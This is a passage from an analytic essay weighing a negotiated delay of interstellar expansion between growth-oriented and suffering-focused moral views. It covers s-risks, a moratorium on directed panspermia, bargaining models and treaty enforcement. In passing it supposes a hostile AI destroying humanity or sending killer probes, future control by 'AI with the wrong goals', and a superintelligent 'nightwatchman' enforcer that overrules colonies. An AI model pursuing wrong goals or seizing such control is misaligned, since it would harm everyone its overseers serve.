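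Dangers that people create could be much greater. MacAskill puts humanity's chance of surviving this century at more than 80 per cent. At exactly 80 per cent, the yearly risk would be about one in 450, some 11 million times the cosmological loss. But only the risk that interstellar settlement would remove belongs in the formula, and that may be a small share of the total.

An asteroid, a supervolcano or a nuclear war confined to Earth could ruin the planet without touching settlements elsewhere. Settlements within the solar system, which the trade permits, would protect against all of these. Other dangers might also reach settlements around other stars. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes Ord's view that war, disease and tyranny on one planet would make the same troubles somewhat more likely on others, while a hostile AI or a collapse of the vacuum of space would probably reach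 them all. The essay is more hopeful, because some settlers would deliberately cut off contact and only a few settlements would have to survive. One reader replied that an AI capable of destroying everyone on Earth could also send killer probes after the rest. The nearest star is about 7,000 times as far away as Pluto, so settlers there should get more warning than people in the outer solar system, though it might not save them.

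Some dangers would remain even if humanity expanded. If such a danger lasts only a few centuries, humanity has to survive those centuries whether or not probes have left, so the danger does not increase the loss from waiting. The same is true of a danger that comes from a particular step, such as inventing some weapon, if people will eventually take that step anyway. If the danger never ends and can strike every settlement at once, a delay loses a share of the future that matches the risk during the delay. But civilisation would then be unlikely to last long enough to reach most galaxies, so there is much less to lose.

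The political scientist Daniel Deudney and the philosopher Émile Torres have warned that expansion might also create new dangers, including wars between worlds, that are greater than the ones we face now. If they are right, the second term in the formula is negative and a growth-oriented party gains safety by waiting. Shulman, by contrast, expects risk at home to fall. He thinks that a civilisation that gets through the next few centuries could reduce its risk to about one in a million per century. Even if expansion removed all of that remaining risk, a ten-thousand-year wait would lose only about 0.01 per cent.

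People whose values level off as resources grow should worry far more about catastrophe than about lost galaxies. Extinction would destroy everything they care about, so a one-in-a-million yearly risk of it matters about a hundred trillion times as much to them as the loss from receding galaxies. They might insist on a few early settlements around other stars and then let everything else wait indefinitely.

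The wait might also never end. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause on AI could go wrong, since a moratorium that people accepted as brief could become permanent. A ban on expansion could also become permanent, especially if it had no end date. For a total utilitarian, a 1 per cent chance of this is as bad as losing the galaxies that would recede out of reach over 50 million years, even if the planned wait is only a century.

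### Who would wait, and for how long

A patient growth-oriented party might choose to wait even without a bargain. In an earlier model that Bostrom summarises, the best time to act is when the yearly proportional gain in safety has fallen to the yearly background risk. The same rule applies to expansion if the yearly loss also includes the galaxies that recede out of reach.

Suppose that expansion today has a 10 per cent chance of being worthless, and that research halves this chance every century. A total utilitarian who faces no other danger should wait about 2,200 years before launching. If staying home carries a risk of one in a million a year that expansion would remove, she should wait about 940 years. Someone who discounts at 0.1 per cent a year should launch immediately. These numbers are invented, but the parties would still differ under most other assumptions. A party makes a concession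 only if it waits longer than it would have chosen to anyway.

The table gives the share of the value of expansion that each party would lose, before counting anything gained by waiting.

| Growth-oriented party | 100-year wait | 10,000-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| Counts galaxies equally, no discounting, no removable risk | 0.000002% | 0.0002% |
| The same, with a removable risk of one in a million a year | 0.01% | 1% |
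| Discounts at 0.1% a year | 9.5% | 99.995% |
| Discounts at 1% a year | 63% | almost 100% |
| Wants other stars only for people alive today, who live 1,400 more years on average | 7% | 99.9% |

Growth-oriented parties lose little from delay if they don't discount the future and expect civilisation to be nearly as safe around one star as around many. They include the total utilitarians who most want the distant galaxies, as long as they can trust that the wait will end. People who see little added value in growth beyond a certain point also lose little, once they have backup settlements. Investors and people who discount the future would give up nearly everything they hoped to gain from expansion if they promised to wait ten thousand years. But most of what they want is close to home, so an exemption for nearby stars would meet most of their objection.

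## Ethical argument: what suffering-focused values gain from waiting

In a future civilisation with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones, only one being in ten billion would be unhappy. Most growth-oriented people would be delighted with that civilisation, but it would contain over a million billion times as many unhappy beings as there are people alive today.

The example comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), which defines suffering risks, or s-risks, as risks of events that would cause suffering on a cosmically significant scale. Such an event can happen in a future that many people would still consider very good on balance. Their judgment depends on their "normative exchange rate", which is how much happiness they think it takes to counterbalance a given amount of suffering. If everyone's happiness and suffering are equally intense,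 the future in the example is good on balance at any rate below ten billion to one. Someone who thinks nothing can make up for torture would reject that future if even one of the unhappy beings were tortured.

The Center on Long-Term Risk compares efforts to prevent human extinction to buying lottery tickets. A few tickets win a utopia, but others bring suffering on an unprecedented scale. The more weight people give to suffering, the less they should want to play. The Center advises suffering-focused people to remove as many of the terrible tickets as possible, and a delay in expansion might give them time to do this.

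### Where the suffering would come from

Tomasik estimates a 70 per cent chance that settling space would increase suffering. He reached this figure by considering how settlers might reduce suffering. For most of the ways he considered, he found another in which settlers might increase it by at least as much.

For example, the philosopher David Pearce has suggested "cosmic rescue missions", in which probes would help suffering wild animals on other planets. Tomasik objects that nobody has found any such planets, that alien life may consist mostly of bacteria and plants, and that environmentalists would want to leave it alone. More planets can probably support life than already have it, so settlers may have more opportunities to create wild animals than to rescue them. Sending microbes to other planets is also much easier than rescuing animals there.

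He would expect total suffering to rise even if every planet within reach were full of suffering animals and the settlers were determined to help them all. A civilisation that collected most of a star's energy could run far more minds than it rescued. If hardly any of those minds suffered, though, the rescue could outweigh the harm.

Settlers could create suffering minds without being cruel. Scientists might simulate evolution on many kinds of planet to learn what aliens are like, and most of the simulated animals would die young, as real ones do. An AI preparing for war might rehearse battles in such detail that the simulated fighters could suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that if two groups are in conflict and only one is compassionate, the other can extort concessions by threatening to create suffering.

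Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more hopeful in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They argue that whoever controls the future will probably share some of our considered values or care about things that we think don't matter, and is very unlikely to want exactly what we would hate. Even a little concern for the minds that a civilisation used as tools could make those minds' lives pleasant, and some people would deliberately create blissful minds. They conclude that settlement is probably good on most views that judge outcomes by welfare, but not on strongly suffering-focused ones. A suffering-focused reader could agree with all of this and still be alarmed, because factory farming arose without any hatred of animals, and indifference could produce something similar in space.

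### An empty planet can wait

Settling a planet may be impossible to undo, so waiting preserves the choice between settling it and leaving it empty. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, a draft paper, applies this argument to planets seeded with microbes. Engineers would make the microbes as hardy as possible to give the project the best chance of success, and the resulting biosphere might last for trillions of years.

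Emptying the planet would also be morally difficult. Many people who think it wrong to create a world of starving animals would also think it wrong to kill those animals once they existed. The draft defends holding both views by pointing out that we can oppose killing orphans and still condemn parents who conceive a child they intend to abandon. A suffering-focused party that planned to correct its mistakes afterwards might be unable to bring itself to do so. Before launch, it only has to keep a capsule on the ground. A recall signal extends that opportunity only until the probe arrives.

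Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for what someone gains by waiting for information before making an irreversible choice. *Option value, an introductory guide* traces the idea to 1974 papers by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry, and notes that the gain doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

Even weak evidence can be worth waiting for. If an undecided total utilitarian thinks that expansion is as likely to be good as bad, and that the possible gain and loss are the same size, launching now has an expected value of zero for her. If she waits for research that is right 51 per cent of the time, and launches only if the result is favourable, she gains on average 1 per cent of the value of a good future. Over a wait of ten thousand years, the expansion of space would take away about two millionths of that gain.

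Someone who counts only suffering needs much more reliable research. Take Tomasik's 70 per cent chance that expansion would increase suffering, and suppose for simplicity that it would add as much suffering in the bad cases as it would remove in the good ones. Never expanding is then better than launching now. Perfect research would be better still, because people could expand only in the 30 per cent of cases where doing so reduces suffering. But if the research were right less than 70 per cent of the time, following it would cause more suffering on average than a permanent ban. A suffering-focused party therefore has reason to prefer a ban unless it expects the research to be more accurate than that.

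### What waiting achieves by itself

Each year of a fixed-term delay that changes nothing else prevents only about one part in five billion of the eventual suffering, but that may still be a great deal in absolute terms. Centauri Dreams reports a calculation by Soryl and Sandberg that about a billion potentially habitable planets move out of reach every year, or roughly 30 a second. Someone who expects settlers to fill those planets with miserable animals could consider a one-second delay a greater achievement than anything people have yet done for animals on Earth.

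But the same person should care far more about the planets that stay within reach. Waiting ten thousand years spares about two planets in every million. Reducing the suffering on the rest by 1 per cent would do as much good as waiting 50 million years, and even a 1 per cent chance of that reduction would be worth half a million years of waiting.

The figure of a billion planets a year also assumes that the missions travel between galaxies at close to the speed of light, but capsules of freeze-dried bacteria could travel much more slowly. At the speed of Voyager 1, they could never get beyond the Local Group. Its galaxies aren't receding from us, so waiting a year would put none of the capsules' targets out of reach. For missions this slow, a fixed delay prevents almost no suffering unless people use the time to learn something or reach an agreement.

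### The proposed moratorium on seeding planets

Soryl and Sandberg come closest to a worked-out proposal in *Acta Astronautica*, where they call for a temporary moratorium on directed panspermia. Some people very much want to seed other planets with life. Michael Mautner, for instance, has proposed a "panbiotic ethics" that, as Tomasik explains, aims to maximise the amount of life in the galaxy.

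The technology may not be far off. Soryl and Sandberg think a one-kilogram container of bacterial spores would be enough for a mission. When frozen and dried, the hardiest bacteria can survive as much radiation as they would receive on Earth over hundreds of millions of years. Sandberg expects such missions to become affordable for small countries and wealthy individuals, so a single enthusiast might make the decision for everyone.

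Sandberg and Soryl judge seeding by biocentrism and by its opposite, welfarism, which values only how well lives go for those who live them. They also ask what to do while nobody knows which theory is right. Sandberg says he leans towards one theory and Soryl towards the other, and that most moral views lie in between.

Even biocentrists can have reasons to hold back from seeding other worlds with life. Koberlein (2025), in *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, explains that some want as much life as possible, but others care more about its variety. Someone who values variety might approve of seeding only as a last resort, because microbes from Earth could contaminate worlds that have their own life.

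Soryl and Sandberg recommend waiting because the outcome is uncertain and may be irreversible, and because countries don't coordinate their use of space technology. They are less clear about when the wait should end. In their abstract, they call for a moratorium until people can predict the long-term outcomes well enough to make an ethically robust decision. In a passage that Centauri Dreams quotes, they ask for a clear strategy "without risking the creation of astronomical suffering" and say that seeding shouldn't happen without widespread agreement among people who care about the long-term future of space.

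These standards could lead to different conclusions. An excellent forecast might put the chance of astronomical suffering at 2 per cent, which would meet the demand for prediction but not the demand for a strategy without risk. If the moratorium also requires widespread agreement, the most worried people have something close to a veto.

Sandberg adds that we can't wait too long, because we are under cosmic time pressure. This pressure is very light, since the loss from receding galaxies is one part in five billion a year. Sivula (2022) points out in *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia* that humanity's own survival could set a much tighter deadline. Although Earth can support life for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, humans are the only species on Earth that can send life elsewhere, and Sivula cites Ord's estimate that they have a one-in-six chance of not surviving the next century.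 If that is right, a biocentrist who accepts a hundred-year moratorium gives up about 17 per cent of the chance of ever seeding anything, roughly eight million times the loss from receding galaxies over the same period.

Sivula also argues for seeding on the basis of moral uncertainty. A person who values life might believe that more of it is always better, that extra life adds less and less value, or that it adds none. On all three views, seeding could at worst waste money. The possibility of suffering undermines this argument because it introduces a view on which seeding could be one of the worst things anyone ever does.

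He concludes that humanity should hold off on seeding planets for now. He thinks the case for seeding would be robust if people were sufficiently confident that life is rare in the galaxy, that the mission wouldn't seriously threaten life elsewhere, and that suffering probably wouldn't dominate on the seeded planets. Research could plausibly meet the second condition, since missions could choose newly formed planets or ones where oxygen has prevented life from starting. The condition about suffering is harder to meet, and he still argues for caution in his dissertation, *Essays in space ethics* (2025).

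The philosopher Tony Milligan, whom Sivula discusses, thinks the standard of safety could be lower if humanity were in greater danger. A moratorium might therefore include an exception for emergencies. A suffering-focused party would be wary of such an exception, because a dying civilisation would launch in a hurry and leave nobody to deal with the results.

O'Brien (2021), in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, thinks we can already predict the outcome. He argues that natural selection makes suffering common on Earth, so we should expect it to be common wherever else animals evolve. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* adds that evolution favours pain because pain is a simple and very effective way to steer animals away from danger.

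O'Brien also has an objection that doesn't depend on the total amount of suffering. He argues that creators have duties to the sentient beings they create, including a duty to give them "a reasonable chance of flourishing". A bullfrog lays between 6,000 and 20,000 eggs in a season. In a stable population, each pair of frogs has on average two offspring that survive to breed, so an egg's chance of doing so is at best about one in 3,000. Many die before they can feel anything, but many others die later, as tadpoles that can. If a creator owes this duty to each tadpole separately, giving a few of them good lives doesn't fulfil the duty to the rest.

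People who send microbes to another planet would die billions of years before the first animal evolved there, so they couldn't look after it. On this argument, better forecasts could justify ending a moratorium on sending microbes only if they showed that the animals would do well on their own. Settlers who stayed with the beings they created could at least try to fulfil their duties to them.

Centauri Dreams argues that the worry about suffering is unpersuasive because all life involves some suffering, yet we choose to live. But the people who make that choice have survived long enough to make it, and most wild animals die before they reach a comparable stage of life.

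### What a guarantee would require

Suppose the parties agree that expansion can begin once somebody guarantees the welfare of the beings it will create. They still have to decide what counts as a guarantee.

If a party insists on certainty that expansion won't lead to dystopian outcomes, expansion will never begin, even if the agreement calls the delay temporary. Tomasik argues in *Omelas and Space Colonization*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, that we can never reduce the probability of such outcomes to zero. A design may have a flaw that nobody noticed, and later generations may abandon the values they inherited. We also don't know what can suffer. Tomasik thinks there is perhaps a 10 per cent chance that, after enough reflection, he would conclude that significant parts of the physical universe are full of suffering.

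The number of stars makes certainty even less realistic. With 10²¹ of them to settle, a procedure that failed once in a trillion attempts would still produce a billion terrible settlements. A workable guarantee would have to limit the share of settlements that go wrong.

How low that limit should be depends on how people weigh good settlements against bad ones. If a good settlement adds 1 unit of value and a bad one subtracts B units, expansion is worthwhile as long as the share of bad settlements is below

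1/(1 + B).

The parties could test whether they were below the limit by building trial settlements. The table shows how many trials in a row would have to succeed before the parties could be 95 per cent confident that they were below it.

| Harm from a bad settlement (benefit of a good one = 1) | Highest acceptable share of bad settlements | Successful trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
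| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 9 | 10% | 29 |
| 99 | 1% | 299 |
| 999,999 | one in a million | about 3 million |
| More than any good could outweigh | zero | no number is enough |

The proposed trade would allow settlements within the solar system, so people could run trials there during the wait. Three hundred artificial habitats, each running for several centuries, would be a huge project but perhaps not an absurd one. The results might be too reassuring, though. Inspectors can visit a habitat near Earth, and its rulers may behave better because they depend on their neighbours. A settlement a thousand light years away would have neither restraint. (Someone who sees no value in good settlements wouldn't accept any of these limits for their own sake, and would agree to one only as part of a bargain.)

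Trials of seeded planets would take much longer. On Earth, roughly three billion years passed between the first microbes and the first animals. Soryl and Sandberg think that genetic modification could speed up evolution about a thousandfold, reducing this to three million years. A patient total utilitarian who faced no other danger would lose only about 0.06 per cent by waiting for the result. But the trial would create the kind of suffering the moratorium is supposed to prevent.

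The parties would also need to agree on how to add up the welfare of different animals, or they could agree on every fact about a trial and still disagree about whether it had succeeded. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future in which a civilisation like ours spreads humans, farmed animals and wild animals through space. The future came out good when they weighted each being by its number of neurons, but bad when they used the square root of that number. The result changed because the square root gives small animals much more weight relative to humans. A human has about 86,000 times as many neurons as a honeybee, but would count for only about 290 times as much. They also had low confidence in many of the model's other assumptions.

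The parties could let settlements go ahead without demanding proof in advance, then monitor them and intervene if one went wrong. People at home couldn't do this, because a report from a settlement 100 light years away would take a century to arrive and an order would take another century to get back. By then, most of the victims would be dead. The monitors would have to travel with the settlers and be strong enough to overrule them.

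On a seeded planet, monitors might have to wait billions of years for the first animals to appear and then manage an entire biosphere. They would also need to keep their original purpose for all that time, because an authority powerful enough to stop cruelty on every settled world could also inflict it. Trials in the solar system could test the monitors as well as the settlements. For example, the organisers could secretly stage mistreatment with actors or unfeeling machines and check whether the monitors noticed.

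### Who will decide when the wait ends

All of this assumes that people will use the time well. The usual argument for option value is that our descendants will know more than we do and can decide against expansion if they find it would be bad.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that for waiting to reduce suffering, future decision-makers would need better values than ours, a better understanding of what settlement would be like, or a greater willingness to act on moral reasons. A little progress in one of these isn't enough, because a civilisation that knew expansion would be terrible might still expand for profit, and if power were divided, a single group could launch against everyone else's wishes.

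They think future people will probably be better informed and better coordinated, and in many possible futures will have better values too. But they consider the option value fairly small, because people wise enough to refuse a bad expansion would probably have carried out a fairly good one. Most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, such as AI with the wrong goals, and those agents wouldn't refuse to expand.

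In the model, the value of the future has a 90 per cent chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, in arbitrary units, and the option to refuse a bad future adds 0.07. If the possible values follow a bell curve centred on zero, people who always recognised and refused a bad future would gain about 0.22, so the option has roughly a third of its maximum value in the model.

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* raises a similar doubt about stopping a bad future once it has begun. It questions why a future would be so dystopian if its inhabitants had the ability and motivation to change it. It also quotes a warning that if humanity settles space before thinking carefully about its values, settlements separated by astronomical distances might be unable to coordinate on reducing suffering.

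Both pieces are about whether option value is a good reason to prevent human extinction, and their doubts have different implications for delay. If people in a terrible future can't or won't stop it, nobody should launch now in the hope of fixing mistakes later, which supports waiting. But the people who decide after a delay might be worse than those who would decide today. Suppose a delay has a 1 per cent chance of producing reforms that reduce suffering by 1 per cent, and the same chance of bringing to power crueller rulers who increase it by 1 per cent. The two effects cancel out, leaving only the tiny benefit of galaxies receding out of reach.

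Tomasik expects later decision-makers to do the wrong thing much of the time. If someone discovered an enormous new source of computing power, he thinks most people would use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. Because people generally want to create more life, he suspects that suffering-focused values will tend to lose.

He nevertheless calls waiting to learn more "plausibly Kaldor-Hicks efficient", meaning that those who benefit would gain enough to compensate those who lose, even if they never do so. Extra concessions to suffering reducers might then leave everyone better off, and he advises suffering reducers to seek a compromise.

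If he is right about later decision-makers, the suffering-focused side should care more about what people do during the wait than about how long it lasts. Waiting a million years without changing anything else would prevent about 0.02 per cent of the suffering, and a century that ended with an enforceable ban on seeding planets might easily prevent more.

### Critics who want the longest possible delay

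Torres, who has warned that expansion could create new dangers, makes a much more sweeping case for delay in a 2018 article on suffering risks. Thomas Hobbes thought that people without a common ruler would live in constant fear of attack. Torres uses international relations theory to argue that a settled cosmos could be similar, with a serious prospect of catastrophic wars. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a blog post about the article, quotes its conclusion that each second of delay is "immensely desirable, and the longer the delay, the better".

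This amounts to an argument for a permanent ban. Torres's conclusion includes no test for ending the delay, and research might struggle to provide one, because the distances that make a common government difficult will still be there in ten thousand years. Waiting would help only if people found another way to keep the peace, perhaps by building limits on violence into the first probes.

Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls this Hobbesian picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive". He agrees that any strategy for humanity's future in space should take suffering risks into account, but he sees a real danger that people will take the sceptics too seriously and so delay or prevent human flourishing in space. According to *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, he also points out that if humanity dies out without leaving Earth,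 wild animals will go on suffering there and on every other planet that has them. This gives suffering-focused people a reason to want expansion eventually, if they are more optimistic than Tomasik about rescue missions.

Even growth-oriented people who would lose little from a delay will share Ćirković's worry if their opponents say that a longer delay is always better. A suffering-focused party would have to convince them that it wants a delay and not a ban by saying in advance what evidence would persuade it to let the probes launch.

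## Bargaining theory: what a delay can buy

Even if a suffering-focused party says what evidence would satisfy it, and the growth-oriented party believes that claim, the two may not reach a deal. Each will compare the terms with what it could get by continuing the dispute through votes, lawsuits and research funding until one of them wins.

### A model of the bargain

Suppose expansion is worth 100 points to the growth-oriented side if it starts at once and goes well. The suffering-focused side expects the same expansion to cause 100 points of suffering. Each side's point is 1 per cent of what that side has at stake, so adding the two sides' points together would be meaningless.

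Let w be the chance that, without a deal, the suffering-focused side blocks expansion for good. At the disagreement point, the growth-oriented side expects 100 × (1 − w) points of value, and the suffering-focused side expects 100 × (1 − w) points of suffering.

Under the deal, everybody waits T years and then the suffering-focused side drops its opposition. Each year of waiting loses a share c of what expansion could have achieved, the one part in five billion that recedes out of reach. It also loses a share r, the yearly risk of a catastrophe that expansion would have prevented. The suffering-focused side gains if people learn or agree on something useful in the meantime. Call the chance of that p, and the share of suffering it would prevent q. Both sides prefer the deal when

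(c + r) × T < w < p × q.

A bargain is possible only if the suffering-focused side is strong enough that ending its opposition is worth the delay, but not so strong that it would do better by continuing to oppose expansion.

(The formula doesn't count catastrophe as a gain for the suffering-focused side, although a ruined civilisation would never expand. Most suffering-focused people would hate such a catastrophe for other reasons. The growth-oriented side might still ask for joint work on safety as part of the agreement.)

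Suppose, using invented numbers, that the deal is to wait ten thousand years. The suffering-focused side has a 1 per cent chance of blocking expansion if there is no deal. The removable risk is one in ten million a year. The wait has a 10 per cent chance of producing safeguards that cut suffering by a fifth. Without a deal, the growth-oriented side expects 99 points and the other side expects 99 points of suffering. With the deal, the growth-oriented side expects 99.9 points and expected suffering falls to 98, so both sides are better off.

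The next table varies the risk and the chance that waiting helps. It gives each side's gain, in points, over having no deal.

| Yearly risk that expansion would remove | Chance that the wait improves welfare | Growth-oriented side's gain | Suffering-focused side's gain | Deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 1 in 10 million | 10% | 0.9 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 1 in 1 million | 10% | about 0 | 1.0 | Borderline |
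| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | −8.5 | 1.0 | No |
| 1 in 10 million | 5% | 0.9 | about 0 | Borderline |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 0.9 | −0.8 | No |

The receding galaxies account for only 0.0002 points in any row, so they never decide whether the deal works.

If a deal fails because of risk, a shorter wait can make it work. The longest wait the growth-oriented side should accept is w/(c + r) years. With w at 1 per cent, this limit is 50 million years if there is no removable risk, about 1,000 years if the removable risk is one in 100,000 a year, and four and a half years if it is one in 450 a year.

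The suffering-focused side may not lose much by accepting fewer years. Suppose that research could eventually prevent 2 points of suffering on average, and that each century of work achieves half of the reduction still possible. The first thousand years then prevent nearly all of the 2 points, and the next nine thousand add only 0.002. At a risk of one in ten million a year, the growth-oriented side would lose 0.09 points over those nine thousand years. The suffering-focused side should be glad to trade them for almost any extra safeguard.

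Useful waits might be much shorter still. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that reflection with the help of AI might make more progress in a few years than people alone could make in a thousand. A reader replied that today's kind of AI isn't good at truly creative thinking, so reflection would go at human speed. He added that people who reason for long without testing their ideas in the world tend to pile up mistakes, and he would rather reflect while expanding. Trials inside the solar system could provide some of that testing without an irreversible launch to the stars.

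### Power sets the price

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines a contest between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, suffering included, and animal welfarists, who would intervene to reduce that suffering even if most wild habitats disappeared. Each group has a 50 per cent chance of total victory, which it values at 100, so the contest has an expected value of 50 for each. They could instead agree to remove 60 per cent of suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the big animals don't depend on. If the ecologists value this outcome at 60, both groups get 60 for certain.

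The gain comes from giving each group the things it cares about most. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a limit to such gains when two parties each control a galaxy and value resources linearly. Even if they found a use for both galaxies that almost perfectly satisfied them both, each would only double what it had. The gain from a delay depends on the parties learning something, but it doesn't require them to find a shared use for their resources.

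In Tomasik's scheme, the terms reflect each side's chance of winning. He cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that two states with perfect information should always prefer a settlement based on their odds of winning over a war. Tomasik accepts that this amounts to "might makes right" and sees no way to avoid it.

Real parties often disagree about the odds. If the growth-oriented side thinks its opponents have a 0.1 per cent chance of blocking expansion, it will give up at most 0.1 points to end the dispute. If the opponents think the chance is 5 per cent, they will refuse any deal that prevents less than 5 points of suffering. The deal in the worked example would then fail, though both sides would have accepted it if they had agreed that the chance was 1 per cent.

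A small movement might also hold out because it expects to grow. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering could grow a great deal, so he wouldn't settle early for too little. He compares this to startup founders deciding whether to accept an offer for their company. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google and was worth less than that by 2012.

On the other hand, early bargains may be easier to strike. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people who aren't yet rich might get most of what they want from modest things, so they could give up a claim to distant galaxies without much regret. Once they are very rich, they may want more of the things they can never get enough of, and they would have to be offered much more to give up the same claim.

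Tomasik doubts that suffering reducers could stop expansion without extreme measures. He expects the people who keep developing the technology to end up with most of the power and to want to use it. He would therefore trade a tiny chance of complete victory for a better chance of substantial safeguards. He also notes that compromise lets suffering reducers benefit in the roughly 30 per cent of cases where he thinks expansion would reduce suffering.

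The last row of the table is a case of what he calls Kaldor-Hicks efficiency, where the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. The growth-oriented side gains 0.9 points from the wait and the suffering-focused side loses 0.8. Suppose the growth-oriented side also offers a permanent ban on seeding planets with microbes, which reduces its own gain by 0.1 points and prevents 1 point of suffering. The growth-oriented side then gains 0.8 points overall and the suffering-focused side gains 0.2. Without a concession like this, the suffering-focused side should refuse to sign.

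The parties could start on a small scale now. Tomasik proposes that advocates and opponents of settling space take some of the money they would spend working against each other and give it to a project both support. Research on how to protect the welfare of new minds would be an obvious choice, because it would raise p.

### Waiting together and waiting alone

Paul Christiano, who used the age of the universe to bound the yearly loss from delay, also considered a pause before settlement. He estimated that society would lose about a billionth of the value for each year it waited, or 0.001 per cent over ten thousand years. But he thought that people who waited while others went ahead would suffer badly in the competition unless an agreement protected them.

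Suppose two equally strong growth-oriented factions can launch probes at the same speed, and whoever reaches a star first keeps it. If one leaves a year early, its frontier stays about a light year ahead, and the other finds the stars already taken wherever it goes. A faction that delays a year therefore loses nearly everything if its rival doesn't also wait, even though it would lose only one part in five billion if both waited.

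With the numbers from the worked example, each faction faces these outcomes:

| | The other faction waits | The other faction launches |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 49.95 points | about 0 |
| It launches | about 99 points | 49.5 points |

Each faction gets more by launching than by waiting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both launch than if both wait. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

A fixed division of territory would remove most of the temptation to rush. If two factions each owned half the galaxies regardless of who arrived first, and everybody respected this, either could safely stay home and think. Christiano expects people to agree on something like this before they settle space. He also suggests that those who aren't ready to leave could buy a share in every ship and put a delegate they trust on board. A suffering-focused party might ask for delegates too.

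He imagined a pause of ten years, or perhaps a generation, for people to deliberate, and wasn't sure that even this was realistic. Digital minds might think a million times faster than we do, and so settle many questions before any ship had gone far. He had much more confidence in fast bargaining than in a worldwide wait of ten thousand years.

Over such a long wait, a single group could spoil the agreement for everyone. In the worked example, the growth-oriented side gains only 0.9 points from the deal, so a 1 per cent chance that some rogue group takes all the galaxies during the wait would cancel that gain. To keep the chance low enough over ten thousand years, the combined risk from all groups would have to be below one in a million a year. If a thousand groups could launch, the risk from each would have to be below about one in a billion a year. A total utilitarian should worry less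 if the most likely rogues are other total utilitarians, who would fill the galaxies with the same happy minds, but that would not reassure the suffering-focused side.

An agreement is probably easiest to reach while everyone still lives near one star. *Space governance*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that if groups rush to settle space independently, humanity could find it far harder to agree on a period of reflection.

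Some of the law that a delay would need already exists. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes governments responsible for authorising and supervising their private space missions, and lets countries inspect one another's installations in space on a reciprocal basis. Nobody has used that right, and *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* doubts that inspectors could follow an interstellar craft. But they could look for launchers and probe factories in the solar system, which is all the inspection a delay requires.

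A new treaty might fail. No country able to launch spacecraft has ratified the Moon Agreement of 1979, which would have required countries to share the benefits of space resources under an international authority. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* proposes as a working hypothesis that the leading space powers will resist any new body with authority over them. A moratorium would require less of countries, since they would not have to share technology or profits, but it would still fail if a single capable country stayed out.

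### What changes at launch

While everyone is at home, the two sides deal with each other repeatedly, and either can respond if the other cheats. Tomasik draws on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which computer programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. The successful programs never cheated first but did retaliate. He advises suffering reducers to do the same by helping space enthusiasts first, then withdrawing that help for a while if the enthusiasts give nothing in return.

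This works only if another round follows. Once a self-copying probe can't be recalled, the suffering-focused side can no longer block expansion, and w falls almost to zero. A growth-oriented group that had promised to treat its new minds well could break that promise a million light years away without losing anything at home. The suffering-focused side should therefore try to get what it wants before launch, while it can still block expansion.

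One advantage of a delay for the suffering-focused side is that it can watch the growth-oriented side keep its promise year by year. But after a ten-thousand-year wait, the growth-oriented side will have given everything it promised, and its opponents' descendants could resume their opposition and demand another ten thousand years. Exchanging concessions in stages would reduce this danger. For example, after each century of waiting, the suffering-focused side could help pass another of the laws needed for launch on the agreed date.

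Tomasik also thinks terms would be easiest to settle before the first von Neumann probes leave. He imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, to which galaxies would transmit digital copies of their representatives. The most distant copies would take 55 million years to arrive, and the congress's decisions would take as long to travel back. A trillion years would allow only about 10,000 rounds of talks, and the expansion of space might reduce that number.

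The congress could send inspectors, but a galaxy with something to hide might destroy them. Tomasik would prefer a balance of factions in every galaxy, so that each could restrain the others, but one faction might eliminate its rivals before help arrived. He also doubts that anyone can design minds that keep learning for billions of years without changing their goals.

Similar problems arise over much shorter distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) notes that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive. A message to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, takes more than four years.

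In the essay's example, Earl on Earth agrees to create bliss that Andy in Andromeda values, and Andy agrees to run simulated copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl will have kept his side for over two million years before he finds out. He may never find out, because creating bliss and running copies of Earl probably look the same from a distance. A suffering-focused party would have just as much trouble telling happy simulations from miserable ones.

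The essay's solution is to send an enforcer with every probe. This "nightwatchman" would be a superintelligent AI that could overrule the colony, but only to prevent a few things, including the seizure of other people's territory and the creation of astronomical suffering. No probe could leave a colony without a copy. Forethought allows that launches might have to wait while people decide on the enforcer's design and rules. If the probes went first, a rogue colony might outrun or overpower any enforcer that followed. (Very slow probes, or ones that can't copy themselves, could safely go without one.)

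A delay used this way would give the suffering-focused side something that outlasts its bargaining power. But it would last even if the rules were bad, and a bug shared by all the enforcers would put every colony at risk at once. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the enforcers would stick to their narrow task.

### Four possible terms

The parties could agree on a fixed-term or conditional delay. They could also restrict what probes may carry, or divide the universe into regions.

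| Term | What the growth-oriented side gives up | What enforcement requires | What the suffering-focused side gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term delay | (c + r) × T, known in advance | Watching for launches from one solar system | Time to learn and build safeguards, with no assurance that they will work |
| Conditional delay | The same, plus the chance that the wait never ends | The same, plus a judge both sides accept | Assurance that settlements have passed a test |
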